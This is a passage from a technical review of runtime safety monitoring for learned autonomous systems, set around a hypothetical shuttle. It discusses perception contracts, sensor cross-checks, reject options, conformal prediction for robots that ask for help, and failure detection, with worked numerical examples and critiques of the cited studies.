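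Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work through such a case. An underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using neural networks for perception and steering. Its designers had verified the steering network with a model of the vehicle, but the perception network was too complex to include, so they assumed bounds on its errors. Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions behind the result:

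- The vehicle is currently in a state that the verification covered.
- It moves as the model predicts.
- The reported distance to an obstacle is accurate within a bound.
- The reported distance and angle to the pipeline are accurate within bounds.
- The detector misses no obstacles.
- The detector reports no obstacles that are not there.

Some of these matter only at certain times. When the detector reports nothing, the accuracy of obstacle distances is irrelevant, but a missed obstacle could be fatal. When it reports an obstacle, a false report becomes the concern. A monitor that demanded all six at once would raise alarms about assumptions that had no bearing on the current situation. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the last two assumptions, contrary to the paper's own explanation.)

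The monitor cannot observe the true distance to an obstacle, so it estimates the probability that each assumption holds. If "no missed obstacles" and "accurate distances" each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.81 only if they fail independently. Murky water can blur a sonar image and break both at once. When the relationship between the failures is unknown, the monitor can only bound the joint probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

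*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in two follow-up simulations. One was of the underwater vehicle, whose fin sometimes jammed, and the other was a standard exercise in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill in time. The assumptions were worth monitoring, because runs that broke them ended safely only 6% of the time in the underwater simulation and 18% of the time with the car.

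The monitors were moderately good. They were scored by the chance that a monitor gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The product of the two monitors' confidences scored 0.82 underwater, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors, and 0.78 with the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67. On average, this combined confidence differed from the true frequency of safe outcomes by 11 percentage points underwater and 13 with the car. When Ruchkin and colleagues tuned the car's monitors to be more cautious, one became more overconfident at confidences above 90%, where a system would be most likely to rely on it. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

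That advice seems right, and the experiments may even make the method look better than it is. They monitored whether the proof covered the vehicle's state and whether its motion and measurements fitted the model. They did not test a monitor for missed obstacles, although the assumption that none are missed matters most for the shuttle and is the hardest to check.

A perception contract also has to cover objects that no sensor could have detected yet. Derajić's condition for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves is that anything still hidden must be far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it comes into view. At 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 15 m to avoid an obstacle, including the distance it travels while reacting. A person who first becomes visible at 14 m therefore breaks the condition even if the network detects them instantly. Because no filter can respond to an object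 before it is detectable, the shuttle has to drive more slowly or have a better view.

New information can also shrink the safe set abruptly. A shuttle swerving left around a cyclist may detect a parked car on the left. It could have avoided either one alone, but perhaps not both. Derajić therefore requires the software to check at each update that the robot is still inside the new safe set, or to keep a margin in case the set shrinks. A related problem is that ordinary barrier filters assume h is known everywhere. Smaili and Berkane's filter phases in the safety condition as an obstacle comes within sensing range, which makes the commands smoother but still requires a correct h from that point on.

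### Comparing sensors, frames and maps

One way to test a perception contract during operation is to compare measurements that ought to agree. If two sensors have error bounds e₁ and e₂, their distances to the same object should satisfy

|d₁ − d₂| ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Suppose the shuttle's camera network reports 20 m with a bound of 2 m, and its lidar reports 17.5 m with a bound of 0.1 m. The readings differ by 2.5 m, which exceeds the combined bound of 2.1 m, so at least one sensor has broken its contract. As with an impossible jump between frames, the shuttle should plan for the nearer distance, 17.5 m.

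To compare camera and lidar data, the software must match lidar points to objects in the image. It uses the sensors' positions and angles to calculate where each point would appear in the image. It must also correct for the time between readings, since at 10 m/s the shuttle moves 1 m between readings taken 0.1 s apart. A small calibration error can pair a person's outline with points from the wall behind them.

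How the system handles unmatched measurements matters more for missed objects. In *CRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that uses camera images to judge how dangerous each object is, for example because it is heavy, fast or hot. Lidar points with no accepted match in the image stay in the robot's map as occupied space, so the robot will not drive through the object even though it has no information about what the object is. They demonstrate the system in a simulated restaurant. The rule is useful well beyond their system because it lets the camera add information about an obstacle but not erase one.

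The software can also compare successive frames. If the network reports a person at 20 m and nobody in the next frame, the person is probably still there. The software can keep them on its map at 19 m, then 18 m, until it has a clear view showing that the space is empty. This covers brief lapses in detection, but it doesn't help if the network never detected the person.

The shuttle can check its network against landmarks on a map. If the map shows a lamp post 40 m ahead and the network does not detect it, something may be wrong with the camera, the network, the map or the shuttle's estimate of its own position. The test takes little extra effort because the shuttle passes such landmarks all the time. But a network that recognizes every lamp post on the route can still miss a child in an unusual costume.

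### Learning the filter from images

All these methods rely on perception to produce a state, such as a distance. Some researchers skip this step and train a filter that works directly on the image. This could help where nobody can write down the relevant state, as when a robot hand reaches between soft or irregular objects.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build such filters. A vision model pre-trained on large image collections turns each camera image into a list of numbers with no direct physical meaning. A second network learns to estimate the reachability value, the quantity that the grid method computes for each state. It learns from recorded or simulated experience, and the simulator labels the failures. If the estimated value of the planner's action is too low, the filter switches to the action with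 the highest value.

The study compared five ways of encoding images, drawn from four pre-trained models, in four simulated tasks: a humanoid robot putting an apple into a bowl, a car seen from above, a small vehicle avoiding hazards, and a car following another in traffic. Adjusting the vision model while training the filter greatly improved collision avoidance. Without that adjustment, a model trained from scratch for the task could match or outperform the pre-trained ones. Filters based on DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, performed well throughout.

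Tabbara and colleagues could also let the filter look one step ahead with a world model, a network that predicts how the encoded image will change after an action. But adjusting the vision model changes the encoding, which makes a world model trained on the old encoding useless. A designer must therefore give up the look-ahead or retrain the world model.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that such filters are suitable for real-world deployment. Because they tested only in simulation, this conclusion is better supported for size and speed than for safety. A low collision rate over 50 runs per condition also does not prove that the filter is safe. The learned value may be wrong for any image that differs from the training data, and the filter gives no warning when it is.

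Derajić takes a more conservative approach, in which the robot first turns its sensor data into an occupancy grid, a map of small cells that are either free or occupied. The learned filter works from this grid, so its guarantee never to count a detected obstacle as safe covers only what perception has put on the grid. The rest of the guarantee requires the learned function to meet the barrier condition, which accurate predictions and collision-free tests do not establish. Derajić writes in the dissertation that such tests support but do "not replace, a formal certificate". The same standard would apply to filters that learn directly from images, which have even less structure to rely on.

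### NASA's runway monitor

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a NASA case study by He and Schumann, combines several of these ideas. It examines an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple controller then steers. All the tests were run in a flight simulator, and each run lasted about three minutes.

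He and Schumann first searched for conditions in which the system failed. They used a statistical model to choose each new test, focusing on the boundary between good and bad performance. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. Success meant staying within 40 feet of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory in the morning and rose towards noon. After 2 p.m., the aircraft's shadow on the runway caused the rate to drop, and the system effectively stopped working.

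They then turned such findings into rules for the R2U2 monitor. The rules cover several kinds of evidence:

- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- The camera image must be neither too dark nor too blurred.
- The network's output must not jump about or stay frozen.
- The aircraft must not be on the right side of the runway and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds, and likewise on the left.

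If a rule fails, the monitor can switch to a second neural network or to a conventional fallback that engineers can verify. The first network performs better overall, but a speck of dirt on certain parts of the lens can make it fail. When dirt appears there, the monitor switches to the second network, which is less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. Another rule limits how often the system may switch, to prevent chatter.

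The design is a good example of using test results to choose what a monitor checks. The time limit also shows the weakness of indirect rules. Time is easier to measure than shadows, but the sun's position at 2 p.m. changes with the season, and the 2:30 p.m. limit leaves half an hour in which performance was already falling. Several rules rely on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, so they will pass an estimate that is wrong but steady and plausible. The monitor can compare the estimate with satellite navigation, though He and Schumann do not treat those readings as verified. They also do not report how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised, so the study supports the design more than its effectiveness.

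### Giving the checker its own sensor

A checker that reads the same object list as the planner shares the planner's blind spots. An independent channel has its own sensor and software. For the shuttle, this could be a lidar with a simple rule to brake if enough points lie in the planned path within the stopping distance. The rule does not need to recognize a person, so it does not depend on whether anyone similar appeared in the training data. It will also brake for steam, spray and blowing leaves, and it can miss dark or glassy objects that reflect little light.

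Several companies describe similar systems. In January 2026, Nvidia said that the driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end learned system with a parallel, conventionally engineered stack that provides guardrails. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer validates the paths its learned model generates. Mobileye describes two perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and says its RSS rules limit the planned path.

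These are the companies' own descriptions of the intended architecture, and they do not establish how often the checker intervenes or how many of the planner's errors it misses. The companies also use "independent" or "parallel" to mean different things. Mobileye describes separate sensing, whereas a hand-written check on a learned planner's path separates only the planning and may still rely on a neural network to detect obstacles. Such a check can stop the planner from driving into a car that the perception system has detected, but not one that it has missed.

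Even separate sensors can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two channels misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from causes that affect both, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters, which is a hundred times as often. Testing each channel alone would still show one miss in 1,000.

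Shared causes of failure are easy to find. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar. Two channels may use the same clock, power supply, map or calibration. Shared training data are a less obvious cause. If developers train a camera network and a lidar network on the same recorded journeys, and nobody in those recordings was lying on the road, both networks may miss a person who is. Using different network designs does not solve this problem, because the gap is in the data.

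Designers can reduce the overlap by using sensors with different physics, collecting data separately and keeping at least one channel free of learned components. Proving that little overlap remains is much harder. Showing a joint miss rate below one in a million would take about three million encounters without a joint miss. Testing each channel separately takes far fewer encounters but doesn't show how often they fail together.

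Designers must also choose how to combine the channels. If the shuttle brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer people but also brakes for the false alarms of both. If each channel gives a false alarm in 1% of scenes, the shuttle could brake needlessly in up to 2%. If it brakes only when both channels agree, needless braking becomes rarer, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a collision.

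## When should a learned system decline to act, and what can then be guaranteed?

The shuttle will sometimes get a perception result that is too doubtful to act on, whatever sensors it carries. Setting the threshold for stopping requires weighing the consequences of a mistake against those of stopping. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

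### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a stop

Suppose the shuttle's network reports a clear road, and p is the chance that it is wrong. A wrong "go" costs C_e and a stop costs C_r. Driving on then costs p × C_e on average, so stopping is cheaper when

p × C_e > C_r, or p > C_r / C_e.

If a wrong "go" is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the shuttle should stop whenever the chance of error exceeds 1/50, or 2%. This assumes every stop is equally bad. If stopping does no harm when the network is wrong, the threshold drops only slightly, to 1/51.

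The ratio of 50 is a value judgement and cannot be measured. An operator who thinks a collision is as bad as 10,000 needless stops has to set the threshold at 0.01%, and few networks could reliably estimate a chance of error that small.

In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri derive the same rule for a choice between two answers and point out its limits. If the penalty for rejecting is at least half the penalty for an error, there is no reason to reject, because even a random guess is wrong only half the time. The best system rejects everything if rejecting carries no penalty.

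Chow's rule requires the true chance of error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that developers can substitute a model's own estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors. Suppose the shuttle's network assigns 99% confidence to scenes where it is right only 95% of the time. The estimated chance of error is 1%, so the shuttle drives on. Measured in needless stops, the expected loss from driving on is actually 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

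*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Cortes and colleagues train a second function to decide when to reject, because a confidence threshold cannot always identify the cases that should be rejected. For example, if a network fails mainly below a certain light level, a rule based on light may work better than a confidence threshold.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

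A survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. An input is ambiguous when several answers fit it. For example, a passenger might ask the shuttle to stop "at the entrance" of a building that has two. More training data would not help, because the request doesn't specify which entrance. Hendrickx and colleagues also count it as ambiguity when the model is too simple to represent the real pattern, which more data would not fix either.

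An input is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, such as a flooded road for a network trained in dry weather. A standard classifier learns to distinguish between known classes, but not which inputs are common. Its confidence can therefore show that an input is ambiguous between those classes, but not that it is novel. Detecting novelty requires a model of the training inputs.

Designers can put a separate novelty detector in front of an existing network without retraining the network, but the detector cannot account for the network's mistakes on familiar inputs. A rejector that uses the network's output can account for them, but it is only as reliable as the network's confidence estimates. A system may therefore need both a novelty detector and a rejector.

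The two cases also call for different responses. The car can settle which entrance to use by asking the passenger. On the flooded road, asking whether to "drive on" or "wait" may leave out the right answer, which could be to turn back.

### Fewer errors, fewer actions

Abstaining lowers the error rate among the remaining actions, but also lowers the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the system acts. Suppose that 1,000 scenes fall into three groups: 800 in which the network has a 0.25% chance of error, 150 in which it has a 4% chance, and 50 in which it has a 24% chance. A stop has a loss of 1 and a wrong action has a loss of 50.

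| Scenes in which the shuttle acts | Acceptance rate | Expected wrong actions | Error rate when acting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 20 | 2% | 1,000 |
| All but the 50 hardest | 95% | 8 | 0.8% | 450 |
| Only the 800 easiest | 80% | 2 | 0.25% | 300 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |

Chow's rule selects the third row, because the chance of error is above 2% in both of the harder groups. Also stopping in 400 of the easy scenes would prevent one more error, which would reduce the total penalty by 50, but the stops would add 400. In this example, a shuttle that never moves has the same total penalty as one that never abstains.

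If the operator lowers the limit on the probability of error from 2% to 1%, each additional stop prevents between 0.01 and 0.02 errors on average, so preventing one error takes 50 to 100 more stops. Hendrickx and colleagues describe plots of accuracy against the share of rejected cases, which show the trade-off between errors and stops at every threshold.

### Building answer sets with conformal prediction

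Conformal prediction does not need accurate confidences. It checks them against past cases with known answers, then returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest form, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Collect N calibration cases that the network did not see in training, each with its right answer.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the network's confidence in the right answer.
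3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error allowance. Call it q.
4. For a new case, keep every answer in which the network has a confidence of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, the system keeps every option whose confidence is at least 0.18.

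To prove this, we rank the new case's score together with the 99 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the score is at most 0.82, so the network's confidence in the right answer is at least 0.18 and the set contains that answer. The proof holds even for a poor network, but q is then high and the sets are large.

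Suppose a robot has four possible next steps, with confidences of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Two of them reach the threshold of 0.18, so the robot asks a person which one to take. If it has three options with confidences of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first reaches the threshold, so the robot takes it. A stricter error allowance of 5% would use the 95th smallest score. If that score were 0.93, the threshold would drop to 0.07, and the robot would ask in both cases.

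The number of calibration cases, N, limits how strict the allowance can be. The rank in step 3 must not exceed N, so N must be at least 1/ε − 1. That is 99 cases for an allowance of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer cases, the only valid set contains every option.

The 90% is the chance that the set contains the right answer, not the chance that the robot is right when it acts alone. If the robot asks a person in half of all cases, and the person always finds the right answer in the set, then all the errors fall in the other half, where the robot could be wrong up to 20% of the time.

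### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, gives the model an instruction and a text description of the scene, and the model writes four options for what to do. If the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the options might include taking the plastic bowl and taking the metal one. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter from A to E, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If conformal prediction keeps more than one option, the robot asks a person to choose.

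Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single decisions and 4 hours for tasks with several steps. The basic guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one, and it may be unrepresentative. With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, about one calibration set in six would leave the true rate below 87%. Ren and colleagues therefore tightened the threshold so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

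Tasks with several steps need another change. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Steps in a real task are also not independent, since each action changes what the robot meets next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right choice. If that confidence was 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 at three successive steps, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A threshold set on these scores covers the whole task at the chosen rate.

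In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, which the instructions revealed only in part. The target was 75% success. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a chosen level. Ren and colleagues adjusted it to make as many planning errors as KnowNo, then ran each method 50 times:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
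|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Across all their experiments, Ren and colleagues report 10% to 24% less human help than with the baselines. In the sorting test, the reported 14% reduction is in percentage points (72% versus 58%). KnowNo used human help more efficiently, but the robot still needed it in 92% of trials, so the result is better evidence for the calibration than for the robot's independence.

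In another experiment, Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards options D and E. The guarantee still held, with the system meeting its 85% planning target by asking for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and that the person answers truthfully. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only about three quarters of the tasks. A perception error would be harder to notice than a dropped object. If the object detector missed the metal bowl, the list of options might contain only the plastic one, in which case the robot would not ask which bowl to use.

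### Acting, asking or retraining

KnowNo can ask what a person wants, but it has no way to recognize that the robot is incapable of doing it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot's control network proposes ten sequences of movements. A world model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. The vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction. Its options include "none of the above", and the conformal set determines what happens next:

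- If the set contains one movement sequence, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person wants the left or the right bin.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls. The corrections become training data for a small additional network that adjusts the original one.

Yuan and colleagues found that the vision-language model was overconfident when asked to choose directly, so they had it first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list has to include the possibility that the person may be left-handed. If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, the model then assigns some probability to "none of the above".

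They calibrated the system with 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, for a target of 85%. In the main hardware test, a robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins. With 20 ambiguous instructions, the control network alone succeeded in 35% of trials. An earlier method, which used a vision-language model without calibration, reached 50%. Calibration and questions raised this to 65%, and retraining raised it to 80%. With 20 clear instructions included, the final success rate was 85%.

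In the ambiguous trials before retraining, the system took a wrong action in 2 of 20 and rightly declined in 5. After retraining, it took a wrong action in 4 and declined in none. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but wrong actions can become more common even as the success rate rises.

The method needed less human control than two alternatives. In one, HG-DAgger, a person watches and steps in at will. In the other, EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests help when several copies of its control network disagree. The figures give the average share of steps that needed a person, with each question counted as one step:

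| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The success rate fell slightly short of the target in the block and nut tasks, which require precise contact. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the world model. Their guarantee assumes that the model's predictions come true and that the descriptions are correct and complete, so the guarantee fails where prediction is hardest. Retraining also changes which movements the robot proposes, so the system needs recalibration each time.

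### What an average guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the answer set may contain the right answer much less often for some kinds of case than for others. Suppose the shuttle makes 90% of its decisions in daylight, where the set contains the right answer 94% of the time, and 10% at dusk, where it does so only 54% of the time. The average is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee despite the poor results at dusk. Calibrating separately for dusk would fix this, if the developer knew that dusk was the problem and had enough labelled dusk cases.

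The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases resemble the cases the system meets in use. If half of the shuttle's decisions take place at dusk in winter, the same system drops to 74%. Only the mix of light conditions has changed, since the network is the same and performs as before in each condition. The experiments with policy steering do not test this assumption, because Yuan and colleagues drew their test instructions from the same list as their calibration instructions.

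The allowed error rate also has to suit the number of decisions the system makes. A sorting robot may make three in a task, but a shuttle that makes ten a second with a 1% error rate would be wrong once every ten seconds on average. Calibrating over whole trips avoids this, but each trip then counts as a single calibration case, so a target of one failure in a million trips needs calibration data from almost a million trips. For now, the method suits occasional decisions with a person nearby much better than continuous driving.

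### Abstaining when conditions may change in any way

Most research on abstention assumes that the data a system receives in deployment resemble its training data. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the case where the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same. Some theoretical work provides guarantees for this case, however large the change.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that no classifier can be reliable on arbitrary new inputs if it has to answer every time. The training data for a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, for instance, had no examples of COVID-19. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new conditions. It trains a classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with the first on the training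 data but disagrees on many of the new examples. The training data cannot show which of the two is right, so the system rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats the search until no other classifier disagrees with the first often enough to continue.

The guarantee limits both errors on the new data and rejections of data like the training data. The limit on rejections rules out a model that always abstains. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that such a model would make the guarantee vacuous. The guarantee cannot set a fixed limit on rejections of the new data, because rejecting all of it may be correct if none of it resembles the training data.

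Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, combine this approach with Chow's costs. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to keep the worst possible cost low. The expected cost per case is at most

α × D + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

D measures how far the new inputs differ from the training inputs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. With α = 0.02, D = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.002 + 0.0036 = 0.0056. Always abstaining would incur a penalty of 0.02.

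The bound is far less useful for large neural networks. With a VC dimension of one million, the second term stays above 1 until there are more than 50 million examples, and 1 is already the loss from being wrong every time. Both results also assume that the right answer for a given input never changes, and require a sample of the new inputs. A shuttle cannot collect tomorrow's images in advance, though its operator could run such an algorithm each night on that day's images.

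*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to systems that act over many steps. The learner imitates an expert from recorded demonstrations, then has to work in a new setting where the physics may differ. It also receives recordings of the expert in the new setting, but these show only the situations, not the expert's actions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, doesn't record how the driver turned the wheel.

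The SeqRejectron algorithm selects a few validators, alternative controllers that also fit the demonstrations. The learner acts until a validator would choose a different action, then stops. For deterministic controllers, Goel and colleagues prove that the number of validators needed does not grow with the length of the task. With enough data, the learner rarely stops in the training setting, and in the new setting it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

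They tested a simplified version, which the proof does not cover, in five simulated environments. After each stop, the expert took over. The results show how much of the performance gap between the unaided learner and the expert this closed:

| Environment | Change from training | Gap closed | Episodes with a stop in the training setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
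| Crazy Climber (Atari) | harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari) | harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

A learner could close the gap completely by handing over at the first step of every new episode, so a closed gap does not show that the learner did much of the task itself. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large change can make their learner stop in nearly every episode, and that they assume an expert can take over at any moment at no cost. The method also needs the change to produce unfamiliar situations. When they gave the walker a single shove at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in training.

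### Asking for help when a mistake is final

Many learning algorithms improve by trying things out, which is unacceptable when one error can kill someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do instead. Each step carries some risk of catastrophe, and the paper measures the agent's success by its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Even a 0.1% risk per step leaves only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

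Their main negative result is that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a substantial rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and over enough steps these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

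Avoiding this outcome requires two further assumptions. An action that the mentor considers safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it would take. It also occasionally asks at random. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

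The bound on the extra risk shrinks very slowly when situations have many features. With n features, it shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. With ten features, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps. The bound on the number of questions is also loose, allowing about 720,000 in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. A camera image has far more than ten features, so the result shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not show that a shuttle could learn this way in practice.

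Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low. The agent cannot work out in advance which is which, but it can ask a mentor. Under assumptions similar to the earlier paper's, they prove that an agent that can never start again can still come close to its mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often.

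Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may end up about as careless. They also assume the mentor answers before the agent has to act. At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels 10 m for every second it waits for a reply, so it can ask for help safely only if it can slow down or stop in the meantime.

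## How well can a monitor tell that a learned component is about to fail?

Researchers build failure scores from indirect signs of trouble, such as unusual inputs, plans that keep changing or a task that has stopped progressing. Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold for such a score, but it cannot make the score better at separating failing runs from healthy ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

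Much of this research concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should instead be judged on out-of-model-scope detection, which means flagging inputs that the network gets wrong. They reason that a monitor should discard wrong outputs, and a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or misclassify a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set often contains examples that the finished network misclassifies.

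Suppose the shuttle's network meets 1,000 scenes, of which 100 are unlike its training data. It is wrong in 20 of those 100 and in 18 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar scenes, so it catches 20 of the 38 errors and raises 80 false alarms. It would still get a perfect score on a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. Guérin and colleagues report from experiments on popular datasets that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, concludes from their work that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error.

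Their proposal changes how researchers should test a monitor but does not provide a new signal. A novelty detector may still be worth installing if tests show that it catches errors, and those tests need to cover different causes of error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists several. A dog may cross the road when the network has no category for dogs. Fog or a faulty sensor may degrade the image. A familiar object may take an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the training images came from summer. Someone may also alter a scene deliberately, which is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor. A backup sensor can help with a noisy camera but not with the overturned truck, because the image of the truck is already clear.

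A monitor can also look for evidence inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from guidance by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which distinguishes monitoring of a network's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. An image can look normal and produce a confident estimate even though the network has not activated the internal features that its estimates normally depend on. The proposed monitor discards the estimate when those features are missing. The paper calls such cases "out-of-model-scope", a term Guérin and colleagues define by wrong answers instead. The two definitions can disagree, since a network could activate all the right features and still misjudge a distance.

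### Learning the edge of the operational design domain

Novelty detectors compare inputs with training data. A related approach checks whether outside conditions are safe for the whole system. Torfah's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which using the learned components does not endanger the system. This domain may be narrower than the manufacturer's written list of conditions. Torfah's framework learns a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave the domain.

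It refines the monitor with counterexamples. For the shuttle, this could work as follows:

1. Simulate trips in varied light, rain and traffic, and record which ones stayed safe.
2. Fit a rule that predicts safety from signals the shuttle can measure on board, such as brightness and wiper speed.
3. Search for trips on which the rule gives the wrong answer.
4. Add those trips to the data, fit the rule again, and repeat until the search finds no more.

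In NASA's runway study, He and Schumann did something similar by hand when they found that performance dropped in the afternoon and wrote a time limit into the monitor. Learning the rule makes it practical to combine many signals. A monitor that uses a sequence of readings can also warn before conditions reach the limit. If brightness has fallen from 400 to 300 units in ten minutes and the limit is 200, the shuttle has about ten minutes left at that rate.

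The available signals limit how well such a rule can predict failure. Suppose the shuttle's network fails when low sun reflects off a wet road, but the shuttle measures only overall brightness. Safe and unsafe trips then produce the same readings, so the monitor must either rule out some safe conditions or accept some failures. Mistakes in the simulator also carry over into the rule. Torfah applied the framework to a case study in autonomous driving, but the published summary doesn't include error rates.

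### Confidence and disagreement

The cheapest signal is the network's own confidence. If a network assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to its options, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely, so a monitor can raise an alarm when entropy is high.

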